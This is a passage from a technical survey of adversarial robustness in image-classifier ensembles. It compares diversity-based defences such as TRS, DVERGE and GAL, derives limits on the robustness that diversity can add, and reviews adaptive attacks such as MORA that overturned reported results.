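The Jacobian method takes the top singular vector of one member and finds the closest match among the singular vectors of another. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the cost of turning one distribution into another. If the match has singular value $\sigma_{\text{match}}$ and costs $c_{\text{match}}$, the penalty for that ordered pair is roughly

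$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{match}}}{c_{\text{match}}} .$$

The subspace penalty is large when the second member responds strongly to a direction close to the first member's most sensitive one. Unlike a gradient penalty, it can detect a shared weakness even when that direction is only the second member's fifth most sensitive.

In practice, the method saves time and memory by first combining the derivatives of all the outputs into the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel and colour channel. It then decomposes each colour channel of this gradient as a 32×32 matrix. The resulting singular vectors have only 32 entries and describe patterns along the rows or columns of the gradient image. They are not directions in the full input space, so the theory for the Jacobian does not carry over directly.

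On CIFAR-10, the method brought transfer between members close to DVERGE's level without generating any adversarial examples. But under white-box attack, these ensembles were less robust than those trained with ADP, GAL or DVERGE. The method's developers explain that their penalty doesn't reduce the members' largest singular values, so each member stays as sensitive as before. They argue that other diversity methods owe part of their robustness to making individual members less sensitive. The method helped most when the attacker had the weights of only one member. On ImageNet, its advantage over ADP and GAL held only for small perturbations, as expected from a method based on derivatives at a single point.

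Chen, Kong and colleagues (2024) argue that diversity measures based on features or gradients have only a limited correlation with robustness. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* splits an ensemble's loss under attack into the members' average loss and three kinds of diversity: in gradients, in predictions, and in a combination of the two. A method that only separates the gradients therefore does not control the other parts.

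### Orthogonal paths inside one network

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity*, used orthogonality without training several networks. Their method, DIO (diversity via orthogonality), gives one network several final layers, called heads. The heads all receive the same features from the shared layers below, and each one produces a full set of class scores. If $W^i$ is head $i$'s weight matrix written out as one long vector, the orthogonality penalty is

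$$\sum_{i \ne j} \langle W^i, W^j \rangle^2 .$$

This penalty has little to do, because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. Fang and colleagues cite a standard result for two random vectors with $d$ entries and a typical length of 1:

$$P\big(|\langle u, v\rangle| \ge t\big) \le 4e^{-t^2 d/8} .$$

A head that turns 512 features into ten scores has 5,120 weights. Two random vectors with that many entries have less than a 0.7% chance of an inner product above 0.1 in magnitude.

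They therefore added a second penalty, on each head's margin, which measures how far the features are from the point where the head would change its answer. If the margin is below a target $\tau$, the penalty equals the shortfall. This penalty acts on the network's response to each image, so it affects robustness more directly than the angle between the heads does.

DIO picks one head at random for each prediction, and Fang and colleagues state that it is not an ensemble defence. The heads gave nearly the same predictions and were about equally robust, so disagreement between them cannot explain any gain. Fang and colleagues argue that the shared layers learn better features because they have to work with several orthogonal heads. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, DIO raised accuracy under a one-step gradient attack at 8/255 from 25.3% to 38.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered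 images. But a one-step attack is much weaker than PGD, and the margin penalty may account for much of the improvement.

### Comparing the methods

Yang and colleagues timed four of the alternatives by training three ResNet-20s for 200 epochs on the same GPU. An ordinary ensemble took 1.0 hour, compared with 2.0 hours for ADP, 7.5 for GAL, 10.5 for DVERGE and 11.5 for adversarial training. The LOTOS figure in the table comes from a separate test with ResNet-18s, so it is only roughly comparable.

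| Method | What it compares | Depends on the input? | Needs matching architectures? | Training time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTOS | Most stretched input directions of matching layers | No | Yes, except for the first layer | 2.4 times |
| ADP | Probabilities for the wrong classes | Yes | No | 2.0 times |
| GAL | Directions of input gradients | Yes | No, but needs Leaky ReLU | 7.5 times |
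| TRS | Directions of input gradients, with a penalty on their length nearby | Yes | No | No comparable figure; needs a PGD search and second derivatives |
| DVERGE | Responses to images that carry another member's fragile features | Yes | No | 10.5 times |
| Jacobian method | Singular vectors derived from the loss gradient | Yes | No | No comparable figure; needs second derivatives and a decomposition for every image |
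| Orthogonal Deep Models | Input gradients of a new network and a fixed reference | Yes | No, though the experiments matched them | About 22 times on ImageNet, compared with fine-tuning the reference |
| DIO | Weights of several heads on one network | Only the margin penalty | Heads match by design | No comparable figure; adds only a few small layers |

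## How much robustness diversity can provide

Even if training succeeded in making every pair of members' input gradients perpendicular, an attacker who knew the whole ensemble could still move all the outputs at once by stepping in a direction midway between the gradients. A linear model shows how much larger that step has to be, which gives a rough upper limit on the robustness that diversity alone can add.

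### Averaging the members of a linear model

Let a member's margin be the score for the true class minus the score for the wrong class that the attacker is aiming for. Suppose all $N$ members have the same margin $m$ on an image, and a small change $\delta$ alters member $i$'s margin by $g_i \cdot \delta$, where every gradient $g_i$ has length $G$. The ensemble averages the scores, so its gradient $\bar g$ is the average of the members' gradients. If every pair of gradients has cosine $\rho$, then

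$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{N G^2 + N(N-1)\rho G^2}{N^2}, \qquad \|\bar g\| = G\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}} .$$

The shortest change that removes a single member's margin has length $m/G$. For the ensemble it has length $m/\|\bar g\|$, which is longer by the factor

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}} .$$

| Cosine between gradients | 3 members | 9 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
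| 0.02 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.13 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.38 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An ensemble of nine members with perpendicular gradients takes a perturbation three times as large to move its output as a single member does. If the gradients have a positive cosine similarity $\rho$, this factor cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, however many members the ensemble has. The failure bound of Hsu and colleagues similarly levels off when failures are correlated.

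The last two rows use the average cosines from *Orthogonal Deep Models* for separately trained ResNet-20s and VGG-11s. Those are cosines between loss gradients, so they only approximate the cosines between margin gradients.

 

On these figures, a penalty that made three ResNet-20s perfectly orthogonal would raise $R$ from 1.54 to 1.73, so the attacker would need a change only 12% larger. The required change would grow by 43% for nine ResNet-20s and double for nine VGG-11s. Training the members separately therefore already gives a three-ResNet ensemble most of the available benefit.

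Even a factor of three is small given how fragile ordinary networks are. The standard network that Crawford and colleagues attacked kept 66.5% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. An ensemble of such networks would need $R = 8$ to do as well at 8/255 as one of them does at 1/255. That would take 64 members with exactly perpendicular gradients, and no number of members would be enough if the cosine were above about 0.016.

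Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, measure diversity by the share of directions that lower every member's confidence in the true class. The share is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$ for two members whose gradients are at an angle $\theta$, which gives a half for identical gradients and a quarter for perpendicular ones. For $N$ members with perpendicular gradients it is $1/2^N$, or one in 512 for nine members. The share describes a random change, so it makes the ensemble look far safer than the factor of three does. An attacker who can compute the average gradient does not need to search at random.

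Adam and Speciel themselves warn against reading the share as a measure of robustness. They would not be surprised if three copies of one adversarially trained network were more robust than three diverse standard networks, although the share is a half for the copies and about an eighth for the diverse networks. In the linear model, with equal margins, the copies are more robust if their gradient is less than 58% as long as a standard network's, because three perpendicular gradients improve robustness by a factor of only 1.73.

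### Where real networks depart from the model

The formula measures changes by Euclidean length. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets of most experiments, the strength of the attack depends instead on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If two members have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, lowering both pixels by 0.1 lowers both margins by 0.1, as much as an attack on either member alone, so the ensemble gains no robustness even though the gradients are perpendicular. With gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the same budget lowers one member's margin by 0.2 but the average margin by only 0.1, so it takes twice the perturbation to lower the average margin by the same amount. If the entries behave like independent random numbers, the gain in robustness is again a factor of about $\sqrt N$. Members that rely on different pixels may therefore be much less protected than you would expect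 from the cosine between their gradients.

If the ensemble votes, an attacker facing two classes and nine perpendicular gradients of equal length only has to remove the margins of five members. This takes a change $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times as long as an attack on one member, compared with 3 times as long when scores are averaged. With more classes, the attacker can also choose whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

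Ensemble members rarely have equal margins and gradients of equal length. If two members have equal margins but perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, their average gradient has length 1.58, so the ensemble is easier to fool than the more robust member alone.

The cosine may also rise as the members become more robust. Wang and colleagues computed PGD examples at 4/255 on adversarially trained networks of four designs. The examples fooled the other robust networks 5.8% of the time on average, about twice the 2.8% for the standard networks described earlier, even though they fooled the attacked network only 14% to 42% of the time.

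Finally, the model assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the attack. At the lowest possible shared cosine, $-1/(N-1)$, the average gradient is zero, so the formula implies that the ensemble cannot be attacked. In a real network, the gradients change as soon as the attacker moves, and the attack can continue.

Gradients that point in many directions can also weaken an attack without removing any adversarial examples. *DIGN* (2026) studies a single network that classifies with random noise, so each draw of the noise gives a different input gradient. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average absolute cosine between draws was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.02 after training the gradients to diverge. The attacker has to estimate the average gradient from a sample of draws. If the gradients have equal length and average cosine $c$, an estimate from $n$ draws has a relative squared error of $(1-c)/(nc)$.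 Reducing the error to 10% of the average gradient's length therefore takes about 130 draws at a cosine of 0.43, and about 4,900 at 0.02. Testing the network with an attack that uses too few draws would overstate its robustness. This effect doesn't protect a fixed ensemble, because the attacker can compute each member's gradient exactly.

### Why small cosines need smooth losses

*TRS* gives bounds on transfer that include the curvature missing from the linear model. They concern a targeted attack, which tries to make model $F$ choose a particular wrong class $y_t$, and limit the probability that the same change makes a second model $G$ choose it too. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Suppose both losses are $\beta$-smooth, their gradients are never longer than $B$, and the change has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. Then

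$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2} ,$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives to the target class before the attack, and $\overline S$ is the largest cosine between their loss gradients at any input.

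The cosine matters because one step cannot follow two different gradients perfectly. The factor multiplying $\varepsilon B$ is 2 if the gradients are identical and 1.71 if they are perpendicular. The table shows the bound for $\xi_F = \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\varepsilon B = 2$.

| Largest cosine | $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0$ | $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ | $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
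| 1 (identical) | 20% | 40% | no bound |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 13% | 18% | no bound |
| −1 (opposite) | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Going from identical to perpendicular gradients improves the denominator by at most $0.29\,\varepsilon B$, while curvature worsens it by $\beta\varepsilon^2$. Curvature therefore outweighs the improvement once $\beta\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.29B$. In the earlier example with the loss $x_2 + 10x_1^2$ and a step of 0.3, $\beta\varepsilon$ is 6 and $0.29B$ is about 1.8, so the perpendicular gradients at the starting point give no useful guarantee. *TRS* also illustrates the problem with two jagged decision boundaries that run very close together while their segments meet at right angles almost everywhere.

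The experiments in *TRS* show the same effect. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, an ensemble trained only for small cosines kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step gradient attack, compared with 44.2% for the full method, which also smooths the losses. Under 50 steps of PGD at the same budget, the ensemble trained only for small cosines kept 0.0% and the full method kept 15.1%. The one-step attack uses the gradient only at the original image, where training had made the cosines small, while PGD recomputes the gradient at the perturbed image after each step.

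The upper bound is hard to apply to a trained ensemble. A single input with aligned gradients makes $\overline S$ equal to 1, but training lowers the cosine only on average over the training images. Taken literally, $\ell_{\min}$ also covers images that belong to the target class, where the loss is close to zero, so the bound is useful only for images from other classes.

*TRS* pairs this with a lower bound. For an attack that always succeeds on $F$, it simplifies to

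$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{d_F - d_G - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline S}}{\varepsilon - d_G} - \eta_F - \eta_G ,$$

where $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on unaltered images and $\underline S$ is the smallest cosine at any input. The distance $d_F$ is roughly how far the attacker must move along the gradient to fool $F$ on its easiest image, and $d_G$ is the corresponding distance for $G$ on its hardest image. Both include an allowance for curvature, and the bound needs $\varepsilon > d_G$.

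This bound is positive only if $F$'s easiest image is harder to attack than $G$'s hardest. If $F$ and $G$ are copies of the same network, $d_F$ cannot exceed $d_G$, so the bound is zero or less even though every attack transfers. The bound also requires a smallest cosine above 0.5, far higher than the average cosines measured between separately trained networks. The lower bound therefore gives little information about the ensembles people actually train, and the case for combining small cosines with smoothness depends on the upper bound and the experiments.

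### Splitting the ensemble's loss into parts

*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, by Guo, Qian, Gao and Zhou, defines diversity as the members' average worst-case loss when each is attacked separately, minus the worst-case loss of their averaged output under one shared attack. The paper proves that computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard even for two ReLU networks, so a method that did it efficiently in every case would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems efficiently.

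The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a pair of networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. Each variable becomes an input that the attacker can push up for true or down for false. The maximum of three numbers represents "or" and the minimum over all the clauses represents "and". ReLU networks can compute both. The resulting network $g$ reaches its highest possible output only if the puzzle has a solution.

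The two members are then $\min(g, z)$ and $\min(g, -z)$, where $z$ is one extra input. Their average can never rise above zero, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is the same whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Each member's worst-case loss depends on whether a solution exists, so anyone who could compute the diversity could determine whether the puzzle has one.

This result applies only to exact answers for specially built networks, and does not rule out good estimates for ordinary ones. The same proof shows that finding the worst-case loss of a single network is NP-hard, so the difficulty is not specific to diversity.

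To get a formula, Guo and colleagues treat each network as linear near the image. With squared loss and a single output, the worst-case loss of member $j$ is then

$$\big(|f_j(x) - y| + \varepsilon \|\nabla f_j(x)\|_q\big)^2 ,$$

where the norm $q$ depends on the budget. For an $\ell_2$ budget it is Euclidean length, and for an $\ell_\infty$ budget it is the sum of absolute values. Expanding the square for the members and for their average $\bar f$ shows that the ensemble's worst-case loss is the members' average worst-case loss minus three terms:

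$$\text{prediction diversity} = \frac1N\sum_j \big(f_j - \bar f\big)^2 ,$$

$$\text{gradient diversity} = \varepsilon^2\Big(\frac1N\sum_j \|\nabla f_j\|_q^2 - \|\nabla \bar f\|_q^2\Big) ,$$

$$\text{cross diversity} = 2\varepsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_j \|\nabla f_j\|_q\,|f_j - y| - \|\nabla \bar f\|_q\,|\bar f - y|\Big) .$$

Prediction diversity does not depend on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, whereas gradient diversity grows with $\varepsilon^2$, so prediction diversity matters most for very small perturbations. For $N$ gradients of equal Euclidean length $G$ and the same pairwise cosine $\rho$, gradient diversity equals $\varepsilon^2 G^2 (1-\rho)(N-1)/N$, which is the shrinkage formula in another form. For binary classification with cross-entropy loss, the paper derives a similar decomposition with only gradient and cross diversity.

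More diversity does not always help. Making one member's gradient longer can raise gradient diversity, but it also raises the average loss, from which the formula subtracts gradient diversity. Cross diversity can even be negative. It is $-2\varepsilon$ if one member has no error and a gradient of length 2, and the other has an error of 2 in the true direction of the output and no gradient.

Guo and colleagues also trained ensembles of up to 12 small convolutional networks to distinguish two classes. As they added members, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, although the average cosine and the members' average loss hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the cosine alone does not describe diversity. The shrinkage formula also predicts this fall in loss, because $R$ depends on the number of members as well as on $\rho$.

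### Two ensembles with the same cosine

A small example in the paper shows what the cosine leaves out. The input is $x = (1,0)$, the correct output is 1, and the attacker may change the input by a Euclidean length of up to 2. The first ensemble averages

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2 = x_1 - 3x_2 ,$$

and the second averages

$$f_3 = 1.228\,x_1 + 1.987\,x_2, \qquad f_4 = 1.228\,x_1 - 1.987\,x_2 .$$

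These functions are linear, so the formula is exact. The table gives the results of working it through.

| Quantity | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_3$ and $f_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Members' worst-case losses | 8 and 40 | 24 and 24 |
| Average of these losses | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.79 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.01 |
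| Ensemble's worst-case loss | 8 | 7.20 |

The ensemble losses match the published values of 8 and about 7.2. The two losses differ because of cross diversity. On the unaltered input, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are exactly right, but $f_3$ and $f_4$ both give 1.228, and this error makes the cross diversity positive.

The 10% difference is small, but the ensembles differ much more when each is compared with its own members. The first ensemble's loss of 8 is no better than that of $f_1$ alone, so adding $f_2$ does not help. In the second ensemble, averaging reduces the loss from 24 to 7.2. Two ensembles can therefore have the same cosine and average loss even though only one of them improves on every member.

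### When diversity makes large networks worse

Diversity can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four methods that could encourage or discourage differences between the members' predictions. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks such as ResNet-18, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. Discouraging diversity left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

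The pattern held on ImageNet with three ResNet-18s. Accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.37% with slight discouragement of diversity, 71.10% with moderate encouragement and 70.16% with strong encouragement.

Abe and colleagues explain this by the large number of predictions that are already correct and confident. When all the members make such a prediction, the only way to make them differ is to make at least one of them worse. Abe and colleagues measure diversity as the members' average loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose four members each give the true class a probability of 99%. Diversity is zero and the ensemble's loss is 0.010. If one member drops to 60%, diversity rises to 0.022, but the members' average loss rises by 0.125, so the ensemble's loss increases to 0.114.

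A diversity penalty would do less harm if it acted only on mistakes, but during training there is no way to know which test images the ensemble will get wrong. Encouraging diversity increased it most on images that an ordinary ensemble would usually have classified correctly. It did help large networks that predict unbounded numbers, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and this supports the explanation.

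Combining networks of different designs avoids the direct harm, but Abe and colleagues found that it brought only small gains. The best of more than 1,000 ensembles combined the most accurate networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions.

These results concern ordinary images and natural changes in the data, so they are better evidence of diversity's drawbacks than of its benefit under attack. An attack turns many confident correct predictions into errors, leaving more errors that diversity could correct. Abe and colleagues also exclude methods that diversify weights, features or gradients, so their findings do not apply directly to LOTOS or TRS. Still, the findings suggest that a defence should not be judged by its diversity alone, especially when the ensemble's members are large.

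### Diversity among the attacker's models

An attacker can also use an ensemble, by computing adversarial examples against several substitute models at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse how well such examples work on a new model from the same population. For squared loss, the expected loss on an altered image $x$ is

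$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction over the population. They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, so strong attacks on varied models should transfer best.

The same equation applies to a defender who averages the models. The defender's loss is the vulnerability term, so averaging removes exactly the variance. Yao and colleagues measured both terms while attacking ensembles of small networks jointly, and the variance was about a tenth of the vulnerability. Averaging would then reduce the loss by only about 9%. In a further test with up to 18 models on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability, so averaging would reduce the loss by around 1%. Little disagreement can therefore remain once an attacker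 optimises against all the models together. These networks were not trained to resist attack or to have different gradients, however, so a diversity method might preserve more variance.

Their theory also describes a trade-off between diversity and complexity. The bound on how far an attack falls short of the most transferable one tightens with more substitutes, less dependence between their weights, and simpler networks (those with smaller weight norms). This fits the earlier result that clipped substitutes were more effective against clipped ensembles. But simpler networks may have less room to differ, so the attacker may have to give up some diversity for simplicity, or the reverse.

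The experiments do not establish how strong this trade-off is. Yao and colleagues trained 54 networks with three levels of weight decay, and late in some attacks the more heavily regularised networks had more varied predictions. On CIFAR-10, the variance among convolutional networks fell during the attack with weak weight decay and rose with stronger weight decay. Limiting the size of the weights therefore does not always make networks' predictions more alike.

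## Attacks designed for ensembles

Diverse members may force an attacker to use a larger perturbation, but they may also make the ensemble's gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, so that an attack relying on it overestimates robust accuracy.

### How diversity can hide adversarial examples

Suppose an ensemble averages the logits of two members, and the attacker may change one input value by an amount $t$ between −1 and 1. The members' margins are

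$$k_1 = \min(1-4t,\; 2), \qquad k_2 = \min(1+4t,\; 2) .$$

| Change $t$ | Margin of member 1 | Margin of member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |

At $t=0$ the two margins change at equal and opposite rates, so the gradient of their average is zero and an attack that follows it never leaves the original image. But any $t$ above 0.75 fools the ensemble, and an attacker who targeted only member 1 would easily find such a $t$. Starting from a random $t$ would also help, because only a quarter of the starting points lie on the flat stretch between −0.25 and 0.25.

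Robustness can be real even when the gradients oppose each other. It would be if neither margin had an upper limit, because their average would then be 1 for every $t$. The gradient at the original image is zero with or without the limit, so the attacker can't use it to tell whether the robustness is real.

Averaging probabilities adds another difficulty for the attack. With two classes, a member with margin $k$ gives the true class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-k})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. The gradient of the average therefore gives the less confident member about 2,300 times as much weight and provides almost no information about how to fool the confident one. The attack also keeps lowering the margins of members it has already fooled, because the derivative is the same at a margin of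 −2 as at 2.

PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds it to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this in single networks trained on voting data. Their outputs were often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, so the gradients became zero during the attack. Changing the loss that the attack maximises restored them.

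### The re-evaluation of ADP

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including three ensembles. One of the ensembles was ADP, which trains its members to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes. Its developers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tested the released networks with progressively stronger attacks.

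| Attack on ADP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding the B&B attack | 5% |
| Repeating B&B on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the fall came from running PGD properly. The original attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.01 in total, just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image. With a random start, about half the pixel values begin more than 0.01 from the edge they need to reach, so ten steps cannot get them there. This probably explains why, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed, random starts tended to weaken the attack in the original results.

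They were also suspicious because ADP's reported accuracy under attack, 30.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.02, was higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network.

The last 7% of images did resist PGD. The Brendel and Bethge (B&B) attack starts instead with a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It therefore does not need a useful gradient near the original image.

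Pang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that ADP could not prevent errors under larger white-box perturbations. They suggested using disagreement between ensemble members to detect the perturbed images instead.

The other two ensembles did little better. In one, which uses an error-correcting output code (ECOC), each member learns to separate a random half of the classes from the rest, and the ensemble picks the class that best matches the members' combined answers. Its developers had reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The original attacks failed because a chain of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax functions made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed part of the chain and changed the loss, which reduced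 accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that use different levels of numerical precision. Ordinary PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at a maximum perturbation of 0.031.

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) returned to ECOC with a different architecture and more diverse members. They found this version more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, though they agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them.

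### Giving the members different weights

MORA, an attack by Yu and colleagues, exploits the fact that an ensemble can be wrong while most of its members are right. Under logit averaging, for example, a few very confident members can outweigh the rest. In their tests, fooling two of eight members was often enough when the ensemble averaged logits, and three of eight when it averaged probabilities. An attacker should therefore concentrate on the members that can most easily change the ensemble's prediction.

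At each step, MORA gives member $m$ the weight

$$w_m = \frac{1}{\tau M}\, s_{\hat y}\,\big(1 + s_y - s_{\hat y}\big) \quad \text{if the member is still right, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $s$ is the softmax of the member's logits divided by $\tau$, $y$ is the true class and $\hat y$ is the leading wrong class. Setting the weight to zero for members the attack has already fooled makes it focus on the others.

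Raising $\tau$, called the temperature, gives confident members more relative weight. With two classes and $\tau = 1$, the weights are proportional to the rates $p(1-p)$ from the earlier example, so a member with a margin of 2 counts 2,300 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Yu and colleagues use $\tau = 5$ for averaged probabilities, which reduces the ratio to about 2.3.

The attack then maximises the cross-entropy loss of

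$$\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_m w_m z_m\Big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(z_E) ,$$

where $z_m$ is the vector of logits from member $m$ and $z_E$ is the ensemble's output. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ divides by the true class's lead over the leading wrong class, so that very large logits cannot flatten the loss. With $\beta = 0$, the attack uses only the ensemble's output, and with $\beta = 1$, only the weighted members. The basic version tries five values of $\beta$ for 100 steps each. The steps start at twice the budget and shrink towards zero. A longer version also aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

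The table compares the longer version with other attacks at a budget of 0.01. The targets are CIFAR-10 ensembles of eight ResNet-20s that average their members' probabilities. Yu and colleagues trained the TRS ensembles themselves from the released code.

| Defence | Original evaluation | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
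| DVERGE | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

GAL, which trains ensemble members to have gradients that point in different directions, kept only about half of its originally reported robustness under the MORA attack. DVERGE kept almost all of its reported robustness at this budget.

Averaging probabilities made an ADP ensemble look more robust than it was. In the original evaluation, three ADP networks that averaged their probabilities kept 29.1% accuracy under attack. When the same networks averaged logits instead, they kept only 3.4% under the same kind of test. The MORA attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% with averaged probabilities and 0.2% with averaged logits, so the two ensembles were about equally weak.

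PGD still overestimated the robustness of GAL ensembles when their logits were averaged. An eight-member ensemble had 53.7% accuracy under PGD, but 30.7% under MORA and 30.9% under AutoAttack. Opposing gradients are a plausible reason, but a simple change to the step size largely fixed the problem. When Yu and colleagues added MORA's components one at a time, replacing PGD's fixed step size with a shrinking one lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 31.4%.

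### Which parts of MORA do the work

In the same test, the weighting in MORA (model-reweighing attack) seems to matter mainly for ensembles that vote. With five voting members, it lowered robust accuracy from 21.1% to 12.9% for GAL and from 43.9% to 34.9% for DVERGE. With three DVERGE members that average probabilities, it lowered accuracy only from 27.4% to 25.9%. Attacking the members' own logits, before any weighting, had already lowered that ensemble's accuracy from 38.1% to 28.5%. For ensembles that average logits, the weighting only drops members that are already wrong, and it made almost no difference.

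Voting may also have been unusually hard for the competing attacks because of how Yu and colleagues got a gradient from the vote. They replaced it with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten. A margin of 2 then becomes a margin of 20, and the gradient nearly disappears. This may explain some of the apparent robustness of voting ensembles under PGD.

Under the MORA attack, voting was usually the least robust way to combine members, and averaging logits was usually the most robust. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, an ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept 46.1% accuracy with voting, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with averaged logits. Averaging scores is also more robust than voting in the linear model of nine perpendicular gradients.

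### Larger budgets

Little robustness remained at a budget of 0.02, which is about 5/255 and still below the usual 8/255. Yu and colleagues tested 36 ensembles, covering four defences, three ensemble sizes and three ways of combining members. MORA reduced accuracy to 2% or less on 27 of them, and to 0% on every ADP ensemble. Seven of the nine exceptions used DVERGE, and the best of these, with eight members and averaged logits, kept 23.3% accuracy.

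Yu and colleagues attribute DVERGE's advantage to its resemblance to adversarial training. At a budget of 0.03, none of the 36 ensembles kept 5%.

### Why the figures for TRS disagree

*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* compared the same four defences again in 2025, along with its own newer, adversarially trained method. On CIFAR-10 it used eight ResNet-20s and a budget of 0.03. The table also includes PDD, which uses dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to make members learn different features.

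| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 5.4% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| PDD | 14.1% | 17.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| TRS | 37.5% | 37.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

DVERGE's 1.7% looks very different from the 55.6% that it kept in the MORA paper, but the budget accounts for the difference. These are Yu and colleagues' MORA results for eight members with averaged probabilities:

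| Budget | TRS | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.03 | 0.0% | 2.3% |

At 0.03, the two papers' results for DVERGE are within a point of each other. The number of members also matters. With three members instead of eight, DVERGE kept only 25.3% at 0.01, which is closer to the 19.7% that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues found for three ResNet-18s when they tested LOTOS under MORA.

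Neither explanation works for TRS. Both papers tested eight ResNet-20s at 0.03, but one found essentially no robustness and the other found 32.6%. Guo and colleagues checked whether a failed attack could explain the difference by trying five more attacks. Some were meant for ensembles with misleading gradients: one removes a member, another uses a random half of the members at each step, and another needs no gradients. TRS kept at least 31.6% robustness under all five.

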